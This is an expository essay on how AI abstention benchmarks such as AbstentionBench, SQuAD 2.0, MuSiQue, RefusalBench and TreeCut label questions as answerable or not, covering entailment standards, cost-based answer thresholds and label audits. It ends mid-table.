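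Kirichenko and colleagues include SituatedQA's place questions in AbstentionBench as questions a model should abstain from. They leave out the time questions, arguing that these typically have more than one answer rather than none. But the place questions also have more than one answer, often a different one for each country. A better reason to treat them differently is that a question without a date is normally about the present, while a question without a country has no such default. Even so, the "should abstain" label on a place question is wrong if an app tells the model where the user is.

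Labels that depend on time need regular maintenance. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions divided equally into four types: answers that almost never change, answers that change over several years, answers that change within a year, and false premises. Each question has a date for its next review, and the set excludes questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. A question can move from one type to another. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023, but will have a fast-changing answer if he marries again.

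AbstentionBench labels questions from FreshQA "should abstain" if their answers changed in late 2024. Suppose two companies had long-serving chief executives in October, and one executive resigned in November. A model trained on data up to October cannot tell the two cases apart, but under this rule it should abstain when asked who runs one company and answer when asked who runs the other. It can do somewhat better than guess, because some kinds of answer change more often than others, but the label still depends on events from about seven weeks that its training data does not cover.

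Tests also differ in whether they give credit for the same refusal. When Vu and colleagues tested GPT-4 without web access in 2023, it declined to answer 60% of the questions with fast-changing answers, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. They gave no credit for refusals, whereas AbstentionBench gives credit for a refusal if the answer has changed.

### What a label needs to record

"Answerable" is an incomplete description of an item unless the benchmark also specifies four things, each of which can reverse the label.

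| Detail | How it can change the label |
|---|---|
| Permitted knowledge | Whether Dublin is Ireland's capital is "not given" in the Wifi passage, but answerable if general knowledge is allowed |
| Date | A 2023 article establishes which game most recently won the annual Spiel des Jahres award if the question dates from that year, but not if it dates from 2026 |
| Place | The question about new states is answerable for someone known to be asking in Nigeria, but not if the country is unknown |
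| Intended answerer | With open knowledge, the Almaty item is answerable for a historian of Central Asia but perhaps not for a typical adult elsewhere |

For questions like the one about the vaccine, the label also needs the relevant facts about the asker. Zhang and Choi left the asker's identity to future work.

A simple way to detect outside knowledge is to ask the question without its context. If capable people or models still answer correctly, the item is a poor test of whether the context is sufficient, unless the benchmark explicitly requires them to use only the text. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded a modified version of Natural Questions from AbstentionBench after checking it by hand and finding that many of its questions could be answered without any context. Yes/no questions need extra care, because a guess is often right. In TyDi QA, a model that always said yes would be right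 on 80% of the answerable yes/no questions.

An item can pass this check and still depend on outside knowledge. Nobody can tell from the question alone where the 2015 conference took place, but given the context, a reader who knows about Kazakhstan can rule out Almaty. Replacing the real names with invented ones reveals this dependence. If readers who answered "no" can't tell once Kazakhstan is renamed Veldavia and Almaty is renamed Mirsk, their original answer relied on what they knew about Kazakhstan. ALCUNA, another AbstentionBench dataset, includes questions about fictional species, which nobody can have read about elsewhere.

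To check whether a question's answer depends on time or place, a benchmark builder can add a phrase such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo" to the question, as Zhang and Choi did, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the question needs a date or place added to its wording or recorded with the label. Software can do some of this screening. After training on Zhang and Choi's labels, BERT, a small language model from 2018, identified time-dependent questions with 94% accuracy, the same as a new group of crowdworkers. For place, BERT reached 81% and the crowdworkers 84%, though the crowdworkers judged only 50 questions of each kind.

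## How strong the support for an answer must be

Two annotators can agree on which facts an answerer may use and still label an item differently, because one requires proof and the other accepts strong evidence. In the example of Ali's train journey from Paris to Marseille, both annotators may know that no train runs from Texas to France, but only the one who accepts strong evidence will conclude that Ali lives in France and isn't just there on holiday.

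### Deductive and defeasible inference

In a deductive inference, the conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true. If there are three dogs on a pavement, there is more than one dog there. Learning the dogs' breeds or owners does not change this conclusion.

A defeasible inference is less secure. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) discusses a news report of a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal and six other people. Asked whether the cardinal died in 1993, almost every reader would say yes. But the report would still be true if he had been badly wounded in May and died of his wounds in January 1994, and if the next sentence said so, readers would have to change their answer.

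New information only narrows the range of compatible situations, so it can't overturn a deductive conclusion. A reader who draws a defeasible conclusion has considered only the ordinary situations and set aside unusual ones, such as the cardinal's slow death. The hospital report rules out the ordinary situations and leaves the unusual ones. If annotators accept defeasible inferences, extra information can therefore make an answerable item unanswerable. Under the strict compatible-situations test, this can happen only if the new information contradicts the old.

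Later text can overturn even a plain statement. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, take an example from the children's book *The Giving Tree*. Someone who stops reading at "And the tree was happy" has good reason to think it was, but the next words are "But not really." An annotator who sees only an extract may therefore choose a label that is wrong for the whole document.

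Doubt also builds up when an answer depends on several facts. Suppose it requires five independent facts, each 95% probable given the context. The probability that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An annotator who checks the facts one at a time could approve every one without noticing the roughly 23% chance that at least one is wrong.

### The dispute over textual entailment

In the 2000s, researchers who built tests of language understanding argued about whether defeasible inferences should count. Linguists had written a test suite, FraCaS, in the mid-1990s, with about 350 examples, most of them questions to answer with yes, no or don't know. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) describes how it covered specific features of language such as plurals and comparatives. The Recognising Textual Entailment challenge (RTE), launched in 2005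 by the European research network PASCAL, had the more practical aim of covering, in one task, the inferences needed for search, question answering and summarising.

In recognising textual entailment (RTE), a system receives a text and a hypothesis and decides whether the text entails the hypothesis. For the question "Who painted 'The Scream'?", a system would look for a text that entails the hypothesis "Edvard Munch painted 'The Scream'". Someone who labels a context as sufficient for an answer makes the same kind of judgement.

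The PASCAL organisers changed their definition of entailment early on. In the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), a text T entails a hypothesis H if the meaning of H follows from T as people would ordinarily interpret it. The workshop held a panel on refining this definition. Under the version that Dagan and colleagues published the following year, T entails H if someone who reads T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true". Formal semantics has a stricter definition, which requires H to be true in every possible world where T is true.

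Under both versions, annotators were to accept an inference that was very probable but not completely certain, and to avoid examples where the inference was not clearly very probable. Under the published version, they were also to assume common background knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive, but not highly specific facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for the search company Overture.

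The annotators accordingly accepted that the cardinal died in 1993. They also accepted, from a text that called Yemen an Arab state, that its national language is Arabic. Another text dated the first settlements on the site of Jakarta to "perhaps as early as the 5th century AD". The annotators marked the hypothesis true even though it left out "perhaps". That label is hard to defend, because the writer had deliberately avoided committing to the date.

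Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch, of the Palo Alto Research Center, objected in *Local Textual Inference: Can It Be Defined or Circumscribed?* (2005). Their starting point was that readers' inferences have several different sources, which the RTE definition mixes together:

- Entailment proper depends only on what the words mean, as with the three dogs.
- A conventional implicature comes attached to a particular word. "Even Bill passed" suggests that Bill was unlikely to pass, because of the word "even".
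- A conversational implicature depends on what a cooperative writer would have written. Korman and colleagues give the example "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived", from which readers infer that some died. If everyone had survived, the writer would normally have mentioned it.
- World knowledge supplies a missing fact. "There are Algerians in Paris" supports "There are Algerians in France" for readers who know where Paris is.

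Zaenen and colleagues also held that testing knowledge of language is different from testing knowledge of the world. In a passage that Poliak quotes, they excuse a language system for not knowing facts about the world, but deny that it understands language if it can't draw inferences from a text. They concluded that the task needed a limit on world knowledge and a way to distinguish the kinds of inference.

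Christopher Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, defended the looser approach in 2006. He argued that it was useful in practice, since a company that receives the complaint "my music player regularly skips" wants to conclude that the customer has set the player up, whether or not a linguist would call that an entailment. He also argued, according to *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), that the task should be natural for untrained annotators, and that researchers should model the inferences people make in practice rather than prescribe which ones are allowed. In a 2006 talk, *Robust Textual Inference*, he described the goal as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that takes.

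Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered in *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding* (2006) that a benchmark can mark which inferences depend on world knowledge or implicature and still keep them all. Their later work in *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007) fits this position. All three were part of a team that entered the third RTE challenge with two versions of its system, one using a strict standard of entailment and the other a looser one.

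### Which premises survive

The critics were right that inferences have different sources, which matters because they fail under different conditions. Adding "In fact, all of them survived" cancels the inference that some passengers died, but no ordinary follow-up sentence cancels the inference from three dogs to more than one. An annotator who records an inference's source therefore also records what could overturn it. However, annotators may not be able to sort inferences reliably, because some have more than one source. The Yemen example depends partly on the word "Arab" and partly on knowing that countries usually have a national language.

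Manning's premise about usefulness also holds. A news search would be poor if it refused to say when the cardinal died because he might have lived until 1994. The critics accept this in their reply, so the two sides disagreed more about how to label inferences than about which ones a system should draw.

His premise about ordinary readers is only partly right. When a second RTE judge looked at each pair without knowing where it came from, the two judges agreed on about 80% of pairs, a kappa of 0.6. The organisers discarded the rest, and one of them then removed a further 13% of the original pairs as potentially controversial, so about a third were removed in total. Participants who later judged parts of the remaining set agreed with the labels on 91 to 96% of pairs, but the organisers had already removed the hard cases. Ordinary readers do share a standard for clear cases, but a benchmark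 for abstention that included only those would lose much of what it is meant to test.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that such disagreements often persist when more people judge the same pair. They also report that the field moved gradually towards Manning's position without ever formally settling the dispute. The guidelines for NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) still call the "most likely true" wording the standard definition. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes formal entailment from entailment by word meaning and by implicature, but acknowledges that in practice the labels depend on what typical annotators perceive. Manning later worked on the uncertainty in such judgements. With de Marneffe and Potts, in *The Pragmatic Complexity of Veridicality Assessment*, he studied how context and world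 knowledge affect whether readers believe that a reported event happened.

Korman and colleagues found a fault in the definition that neither side had concentrated on. It depends on what readers *would* infer, but readers overlook things. For example, "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" implies that Charles doesn't have ablutophobia, a fear of bathing, but hardly anyone would infer this because most people have never heard of the condition. Korman and colleagues therefore require only that a typical reader would be *justified* in making the inference. Unlike a definition based purely on what readers would infer, this allows a majority of annotators to be wrong.

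Korman and colleagues also removed the words "most likely". If a text says that John entered a raffle with a million tickets, he almost certainly lost, but they deny that the text entails that he lost. Somebody wins, and nothing in the text suggests that it isn't John. If a high probability were enough, readers could conclude that each ticket lost, which would contradict the fact that one of them won.

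So labels based on justification can't simply follow probability. John's loss is surely more probable than the cardinal's death in 1993, yet only the death counts as established. Korman and colleagues don't say how much evidence makes an inference justified. One plausible answer is that it depends on what happens if the inference is wrong.

### The cost of a wrong answer

Let p be the probability that the best available answer is right. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining costs c, for example because the user has to go and find a missing detail. The answer will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is (1 − p)L. Answering is better than abstaining when this is less than c:

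(1 − p)L < c

1 − p < c/L

p > 1 − c/L

The engineer C. K. Chow published an equivalent rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it. With c set at 1, the rule gives these results for an item whose best answer has an 80% chance of being right:

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Probability needed to answer | Expected cost of answering at p = 0.80 | Better response |
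|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Answer |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Either |
| 20 | 0.95 | 4.00 | Abstain |

Given the same evidence, a model should answer a question in a pub quiz but should probably hold back when a patient's treatment depends on the answer.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of c to L. If the penalty is 2 for a wrong answer but just 0.1 for abstaining, because the user can supply the missing detail with one tap, the threshold is again 0.95. An easy way to ask for clarification therefore raises the threshold as much as a tenfold increase in the penalty for errors. The strict compatible-situations test corresponds to a threshold of 1, which the formula approaches as the penalty for errors becomes extremely large or the penalty for abstaining nears zero, conditions that are rare for everyday questions.

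Scoring rules imply a threshold even when nobody states one. Vu and colleagues gave no credit for refusals when they tested models on FreshQA, so a refusal scored the same as a wrong answer. That makes c equal to L and the threshold 0, so a model maximises its score by always guessing. Until 2016 the SAT, an American college admissions test, gave one point for a right answer to a five-option question, took off a quarter of a point for a wrong one and gave nothing for a blank. A blank therefore scored 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scored 1.25 less, so the threshold was 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.20. A random guess among five options has the same chance of being right, so students gained on average by guessing once they could rule out one option.

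### The bank cases

The cost rule determines when to answer, but philosophers disagree about whether stakes also affect what the evidence is enough to establish. Much of the debate concerns a pair of stories by Keith DeRose (1992), which Jason Stanley adapted in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005).

Hannah and Sarah drive to their bank on a Friday afternoon to pay in their salary cheques and see a long queue. Hannah found the bank open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one version of the story, no bills are due, and Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow, so they can come back then. In the other, a large bill is due soon and their account is nearly empty. Sarah points out that banks sometimes change their hours, and Hannah admits she doesn't know it will be open. Hannah has the same evidence about the bank in both versions, yet both of her statements sound right.

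Stanley takes both statements to be true. On this view, whether a person's evidence is enough for knowledge depends partly on what that person has at stake. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend a similar view in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002) and later work. Applied to the bank, their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If Hannah knows that the bank will be open on Saturday, it is reasonable for her to act on that and skip the queue.
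2. With the bill due, it isn't reasonable for her to skip the queue.
3. So with the bill due, she doesn't know.
4. With no bill due, she does know, on the same evidence.

Hence a difference in stakes can make the difference between knowing and not knowing.

Opponents usually reject the first premise. Jessica Brown (2008) describes a surgeon who saw a patient in the morning and knows which kidney to remove, but checks the notes before operating because a mistake would be terrible. It sounds natural to say both that the surgeon knows and that she should check. If both are true, knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it, and step 3 doesn't follow.

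The cost rule can also explain Hannah's behaviour without relying on whether she knows the bank will be open. Suppose there is a 97% chance that it will be, queuing costs 1, and failing to pay in the cheques costs 2 if no bill is due and 100 if one is. To skip the queue, she needs the chance to be at least 50% if no bill is due and 99% if one is. She should therefore drive home if no bill is due and queue if one is.

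Fantl and McGrath can reply that it would be odd for Hannah to say "I know it will be open tomorrow, but let's queue in case it isn't". It does sound odd, but the surgeon's case suggests that such remarks aren't always odd. Their view also has the awkward consequence that Hannah could come to know the bank's opening hours by paying off her bill.

Experiments have given Stanley's side little support. Ángel Pinillos (2012) asked people how many times a student would have to proofread an essay before knowing that it had no typing errors. The typical answer rose from two to five when more depended on the essay. But asking how often someone "has to" check may prompt people to say how careful the student ought to be. David Rose and a large international team presented versions of the bank cases to people in more than a dozen countries for *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019) and found little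 sign that stakes affected whether people attributed knowledge.

DeRose instead holds that the standard for "know" depends on the conversation in which someone uses the word. This would make an annotator's own situation relevant. A crowdworker who labels a question about drug doses has no stake in the answer, and might sincerely call the evidence "enough" when a worried pet owner would not.

### Fixing the stakes or recording the support

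The philosophical dispute has a limited effect on benchmarks, because on either view annotators need to know the stakes to decide whether a model should answer. AbstentionBench's "should abstain" label records such a decision, so it needs a threshold for how strong the support must be. The dispute does affect the label "sufficient". If Stanley is right, that label is incomplete without the stakes, whereas on his opponents' view annotators can judge sufficiency without knowing them, provided they have agreed on a standard of evidence.

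One solution is for the designers to fix the stakes in advance. They could tell both the annotators and the models that abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 20. The annotators would then look for answers with at least a 95% chance of being right. If a model isn't told the penalties, it isn't reasonable to fault it for applying a different threshold. Fixed stakes would also remove one reason for annotators to disagree, though others would remain. For example, even physicians reading the same case can differ about how strong its evidence is.

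The alternative is to label how strong the support is, then apply the threshold. The table shows five invented items and one model's responses to them, again with c = 1.

| Probability that the best answer is right | Model's response | Label if L = 2 | Label if L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Answers | Should answer | Should answer |
| 0.97 | Answers | Should answer | Should answer |
| 0.80 | Answers | Should answer | Should abstain |
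| 0.60 | Abstains | Should answer | Should abstain |
| 0.30 | Abstains | Should abstain | Should abstain |

When errors have minor consequences, the model's abstention recall is 100% (1 of 1) and its false abstention rate is 25% (1 of 4). When errors have serious consequences, its recall is 67% (2 of 3) and its false abstention rate is 0% (0 of 2). The same five responses look slightly overcautious when the stakes are low and somewhat reckless when they are high. A benchmark that stores only the final labels can't show this, because nobody can recover the probabilities from them.

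Recording support is more flexible but harder for annotators. Few people can reliably tell a 93% chance from a 97% one, and with a threshold of 0.95 that difference decides the label. Broad grades would be more realistic, for example "certain", "certain barring something far-fetched", "likely" and "open". The raffle would still be a problem, since John's loss is almost certain on the numbers alone. The sensible reply there is to give the odds, which fits neither category well if a benchmark must class every response as "answers" or "abstains".

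Annotators can also write down the most plausible situation in which the answer would be wrong. For the cardinal, that would be a slow death from his wounds, and for Ali, a holiday in France. Someone who later needs a label for a higher-stakes use can then judge whether that situation is too far-fetched to matter, without working out why the original annotator hesitated.

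## Making unanswerable questions by deletion and rewriting

Judging whether evidence is sufficient is hard, so many benchmark builders start with a question whose answer is known and edit the question or its context until the answer should no longer follow. They then label the question based on the edit. For example, if the prednisone question had originally included the dog's weight, deleting the weight would make it unanswerable, and no annotator would need to assess it.

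Editing also provides a steady supply of unanswerable questions, which seldom arise by accident. Crowdworkers for NewsQA, a dataset about news articles, wrote questions after seeing only a summary of each article, yet just 9.5% of the questions had no answer in the article. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) found in *Know What You Don't Know* that even some of these were mislabeled.

The method assumes that the original question was answerable from its context and that the edit removed something needed for every way of answering it.

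### Questions written to look answerable

Rajpurkar and colleagues created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions to an earlier set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers read each paragraph and some of its existing questions, then wrote up to five new ones that could not be answered from the paragraph. The new questions had to mention things in the paragraph, because otherwise a system could have identified them by their lack of shared words. The paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as the name of a company if the question asked for a company.

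One paragraph explains that the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed the tropical rainforest to spread, which would answer the question "The extinction of what allowed rainforests to spread?" The crowdworker instead asked "The extinction of what led to the decline of rainforests?", for which "the dinosaurs" is a tempting but wrong answer.

Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions in their development set. In 20, the writer had used an antonym, as in the rainforest question, and in 21 the writer had swapped a name, number or date. Another 28 used negation, an incompatible phrase or an impossible condition, and in 24 the paragraph didn't imply an answer. The remaining 7 were answerable. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%. At 7%, roughly 400 of the 5,945 development set questions labeled unanswerable would be mislabeled.

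Davis (2021), in *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts*, classes all of these categories except the answerable one as questions with an invalid premise. That fits the rainforest question, but not "Who discovered Y. pestis?", because somebody did discover the bacterium. The paragraph only links it to the Black Death and doesn't say who discovered it. SQuAD 2.0's single label therefore covers both false premises and missing facts.

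To measure human accuracy, Rajpurkar and colleagues had other crowdworkers answer the development and test questions, collecting an average of 4.8 responses per question. They used the majority response and broke ties in favour of answering. If two people out of four marked a question unanswerable and the other two highlighted the same words, those words became the human answer. This rule slightly lowers measured human accuracy on unanswerable questions and slightly raises it on answerable ones. Human responses scored 89.5 F1 on the test set. F1 measures how closely the words in a response match the expected answer, and a correct abstention gets full marks. If a question was wrongly labelled unanswerable and the majority found a real answer, that answer would have counted as wrong.

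### Removing documents and conditions

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) makes questions unanswerable by editing the context and leaving the question unchanged. Each question combines two to four simpler ones. For example, answering "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" requires finding that the first president was Sam Nujoma and that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. The answerable version comes with 20 paragraphs that include both facts. For the unanswerable version, a program picks one of the simpler questions at random and builds a context in which its answer never appears. If it picks the question of who the first president was, no paragraph may mention Sam Nujoma. This is more thorough than removing only the document known to contain the fact, since other documents may repeat it.

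One of the researchers judged 50 items from the resulting dataset and agreed with the labels on 45. The sample included both versions, so the five mismatches could come from faulty deletions, faulty originals or mistakes by the researcher, who had to read 20 paragraphs at a time.

Mathematics problems allow more precise deletions. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, built UMWP from four sets of school problems. Two annotators edited the originals, and an edited problem was accepted only if three volunteers all marked it unanswerable. The dataset has 2,600 such problems and 2,600 answerable ones. In one unanswerable problem, Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, who has 50% more than Eric, and the solver must find their total. Eric's score is missing, so the total could be 32 if he has 6 points or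 48 if he has 10.

Only 32% of UMWP's unanswerable problems lack a key fact in this way. In 49%, a vague word replaces a number, as when Jack receives "some" emails in the morning, 5 in the afternoon and 8 in the evening. A model asked how many more he received in the afternoon and evening than in the morning could reply "13 − x", which Sun and colleagues count as recognising that the problem is unanswerable.

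A few of the edits look more like typing errors. In one, Joshua buys 25 oranges for $12.50 and sells each for 60 cents, and the question asks how much profit he makes on each apple. Taken literally, the question has no answer, but most people would guess that "apple" should be "orange" and reply "10 cents, if you mean the oranges", which is more useful than a refusal. Five volunteers who attempted 200 UMWP items averaged an F1 of 93.16 at identifying the unanswerable ones, so their judgments did not always match labels that three other people had unanimously approved.

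### Rewriting by language models

Language models can make edits like these in bulk. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) compiled 176 editing strategies in six categories: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions. Each category has three intensities. Low-intensity edits should leave the question answerable, while medium and high ones should make refusal the right response. For example, a low-intensity deletion might remove the month from a date when the question asks only for the year. A medium one might replace the price of a purchase with "an undisclosed amount" when the question asks what it cost.

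Four language models made the edits, and only edits that all four approved were kept. This produced 1,600 items from 100 questions with a single Wikipedia passage each, and 1,506 items from another 100 questions with ten passages each. A human expert examined 180 items from each set and passed 93.1% of those from the first and 88.3% of those from the second.

Muhamed and colleagues call the 93.1% "human agreement" and compare it favourably with agreement between annotators on older entailment datasets. The comparison is too generous, because their expert could see what each edit was meant to achieve, whereas annotators in agreement studies normally don't know the expected label. But an item could also fail for clumsy wording or the wrong intensity, so the 6.9% that failed weren't all mislabelled. Requiring all four checkers to agree was also a weaker test than it sounds. On single-passage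 items, GPT-4o and Nova-Pro approved over 99% of the edits whichever model had made them, so the result depended almost entirely on the other two checkers, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

Some of the examples that illustrate the strategies have doubtful labels. One asks who manned the boats, given the sentence "The old man the boats", and the expected response is to refuse because the sentence is ambiguous. Readers stumble because they first take "the old man" as a phrase, but the only grammatical reading is that old people man the boats, so the question can be answered. Another asks what the dog did in "The dog the cat the rat bit chased ran away". This sentence is also hard to read, but the question still has an answer, which is that the dog ran away.

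The first assumption, that the original question was answerable, can fail too. The paper's main illustration starts from the question "When did the East India Company take control of India?" and a passage stating that the company gained a foothold there in 1611. The listed answer is 1611, although gaining a foothold is not the same as taking control. Muhamed and colleagues kept only single-passage questions that all their leading models answered correctly before editing. Passing that filter means only that the models agreed with the answer key, which may be wrong about what the passage supports.

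RefusalBench also requires models to name the right reason for refusing, which makes its "refusal accuracy" stricter than abstention recall. On single-passage items with the wrong level of detail, the models abstained 94% of the time on average but gave the intended reason only 8% of the time. Most chose "missing information" instead. Both reasons can be accurate, as when a question asks for the average salary of fifty employees and the passage gives two salaries.

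### Was the deleted information necessary?

A question can still be answerable after a fact used in its standard solution is deleted, because there may be another way to reach the answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues found such cases when they audited AbstentionBench.

The simplest reason a question stays answerable after a deletion is redundancy. If a class of 30 has 12 girls and 18 boys, deleting the number of boys changes nothing, because 30 − 12 is still 18. Redundancy is harder to spot in prose. If the question is who succeeded Namibia's first president, MuSiQue's program could remove every paragraph that mentions Sam Nujoma, who held that office, but leave one describing Pohamba as the second president. That paragraph would still answer the question, and a search for Nujoma's name would not find it.

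The answerer may also already know the deleted fact. Another MuSiQue question is about the currency used in the place where Billy Giles died. The intended steps are that Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound. If the context establishes only that he died in Belfast, many readers can supply the rest from memory, so the question can be labelled answerable or unanswerable only if the benchmark's rules specify whether outside knowledge is allowed.

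Models may remember the original question and fill in what was deleted. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested models on SUM, a set of altered competition problems. In one, an appliance costs three payments of $29.98 plus a shipping charge whose amount has been deleted. A model supplied $9.99 and completed the calculation. Liu and colleagues classify this as a hallucination, but many of SUM's source problems have been public for years, so the model may have recalled the figure. The answer is unjustified either way, because the edit could also have changed the charge, but recalling a number is a different fault from inventing one.

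Multiple-choice options can also reveal the answer. Suppose a problem reads "Tom bought four pens at $3 each. How much did he spend?", and an editor deletes "four". The total could now be any multiple of $3. But if the options are $7, $10, $12 and $14, only $12 is possible. A reader who can assume that one option is correct can still answer, so an editor has to check the options as well as the text. AbstentionBench's sliding-ladder question, for instance, kept its four options after the measurements were removed.

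### Detecting the edit instead of the gap

An edit can remove the right information and still make a poor test if it leaves wording that reveals the label. For example, if the edit replaces a price with "an undisclosed amount", a model can learn to abstain whenever it sees "undisclosed", without checking whether the price appears elsewhere.

Rajpurkar and colleagues measured how much easier automatic edits are to detect. They trained and tested the same systems on three datasets. The test portion of each had roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The table gives the scores of the best system, DocQA + ELMo.

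| How the unanswerable questions were made | F1 |
|---|---|
| Pairing a question with another paragraph from the same article | 83.0 |
| Swapping names, numbers and antonyms by rule | 89.6 |
| Crowdworkers writing new questions (SQuAD 2.0) | 67.6 |

Wrong labels also lower scores, so they may cause some of the extra difficulty of SQuAD 2.0. But if 7% of the unanswerable half of the questions are mislabelled, that explains at most 3.5 points of a gap of 15 or more.

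According to *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025), Yatskar found many of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions relatively easy because the crowdworkers who wrote them left distinctive cues, such as jumbled names and false premises. Unedited questions can also contain cues. People asked the questions in Natural Questions and TyDi QA without seeing the documents, yet *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) reports that models could easily predict answerability from the wording of the question alone.

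Better evidence that models learn the method of construction comes from training on one method and testing on another. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *AGent*, left questions unchanged and paired them with similar paragraphs that lacked the answer. For example, a question asks for an algorithm that can conveniently test whether large numbers are prime, and its new paragraph mentions trial division without indicating whether it is convenient for large numbers. Tran and colleagues trained six older language models on each kind of unanswerable question, along with answerable ones, and tested them on both kinds:

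| Trained on | Average F1 on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions | Average F1 on AGent's unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79 | 49 |
| AGent | 30 | 81 |

A model that had learned to check whether a paragraph supports an answer should have done well on both. The 49 is partly due to selection, because Tran and colleagues kept only items that at least two of six similar models had wrongly tried to answer, but such selection doesn't explain the 30.

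Selecting difficult items in this way can also select mislabelled ones. If several models find an answer to a supposedly unanswerable question, the question may in fact be answerable. Tran and colleagues therefore added a filter, tuned on 200 hand-labelled items, to remove questions that were probably answerable. Three experts then checked 100 of the remaining SQuAD-based items and estimated the error rate at 10%, or 6% after reading one another's reasons. Without such a filter, the hardest part of a benchmark could also have the most wrong labels.

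Pairing partly solves the problem of telltale signs. MuSiQue pairs each question with two contexts, only one of which is sufficient to answer it, and gives a model credit only if it classifies both correctly. A model given only the question must classify both the same way, so it always scores zero. Signs in the paragraphs are harder to rule out. A model given the paragraphs without the question scored only 1.6 out of 100, but credit also required finding the answer, which is nearly impossible without the question. The low score therefore doesn't prove that the two contexts look alike.

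RefusalBench's low-intensity edits are another safeguard, because these questions should still be answered and a model that refuses whenever it detects an edit will get them wrong. On single-passage items, models answered only 66% of these questions on average. Some refusals may have been reactions to the edit itself, but some edits may have created real doubt about the answer.

### Construction by proof

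Showing that a deleted fact was necessary is easiest when a program writes the whole problem. *TreeCut* (Ouyang, 2025) generates puzzles about food prices from simple equations. In one, a burger costs $14, three scrambled eggs cost $4 less than two burgers, and a BLT sandwich costs $13 less than three scrambled eggs. An egg therefore costs (28 − 4)/3 = $8, and the sandwich costs 24 − 13 = $11. The puzzle also includes an irrelevant sentence about pies.

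To make the puzzle unanswerable, the program deletes the sentence linking eggs to burgers. The sandwich still costs $13 less than three eggs, but it would cost $11 if an egg costs $8 and $14 if an egg costs $9. In every puzzle of this kind, the deletion leaves the price in question in a group of k unknown prices linked by only k − 1 equations. If one of these prices changes slightly, the others can change with it so that every equation still holds, so the answer isn't fixed. The solver also can't pick the answer from a list of options or recall it from real-world prices.

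Labels this reliable make a model's assumptions easier to assess. On the smallest unanswerable puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini gave an answer 42% of the time. Ouyang checked 20 of these failures, and in all of them o3-mini had assumed that a dish costs the same at different restaurants. In one puzzle, lasagne costs $6 at the first restaurant. o3-mini assumed that pizza costs the same at both restaurants and concluded that lasagne costs $11 at the second, which contradicts the assumption that a dish has the same price everywhere. In ordinary conversation, it might be reasonable to assume equal prices unless something contradicted it, but here the puzzle rules it out.

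Even when a question is provably unanswerable, surface features can reveal its label. The burger puzzle has four foods and four statements about prices, and the deletion leaves four foods but only three statements. TreeCut always produces this pattern, so a model could get every label right by counting. One fix would be to add an irrelevant statement such as "a salad costs $2 less than a soup" to some answerable puzzles. This would add two foods but only one statement, without changing the answer.

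Making it certain that a question is unanswerable tends to make the question less realistic. TreeCut's problems give the price of a café's eggs relative to its burgers, which no real café does, and its prompt tells models to reply "unknown" if the conditions are insufficient. The owner of the dog on prednisone gives no such hint and doesn't list the relevant variables. To notice that the weight is missing, a model has to know that "mg/kg" refers to body weight and that dogs vary in size. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this limitation in RefusalBench, whose artificial defects may not capture the messier gaps in real information. QuestBench's school mathematics problems are a compromise, with both natural wording and equations that a program can check.

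## Wrong labels or wrong models: the 2026 audit of AbstentionBench

Many of AbstentionBench's unanswerable items came from edits like these. In an appendix to their June 2026 paper about a new training method, Li, Zhou and colleagues audited the labels of all 20 datasets to explain why large models scored little better on the benchmark than small ones. Part of their explanation is that wrong labels lower every model's score and make training methods look more alike than they are.

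### Four models against the label

For each item, they recorded whether each of four models abstained or answered. They flagged an item if all four made the same decision and the label called for the opposite one. A dataset's "consensus-wrong rate" is the share of its items that they flagged:

consensus-wrong rate = flagged items / audited items

The audit covered the 35,641 items on which all four models produced valid output. Of these, 3,821 (10.7%) were flagged, and some datasets had far more flags than others.

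| Dataset | Contents | Items | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
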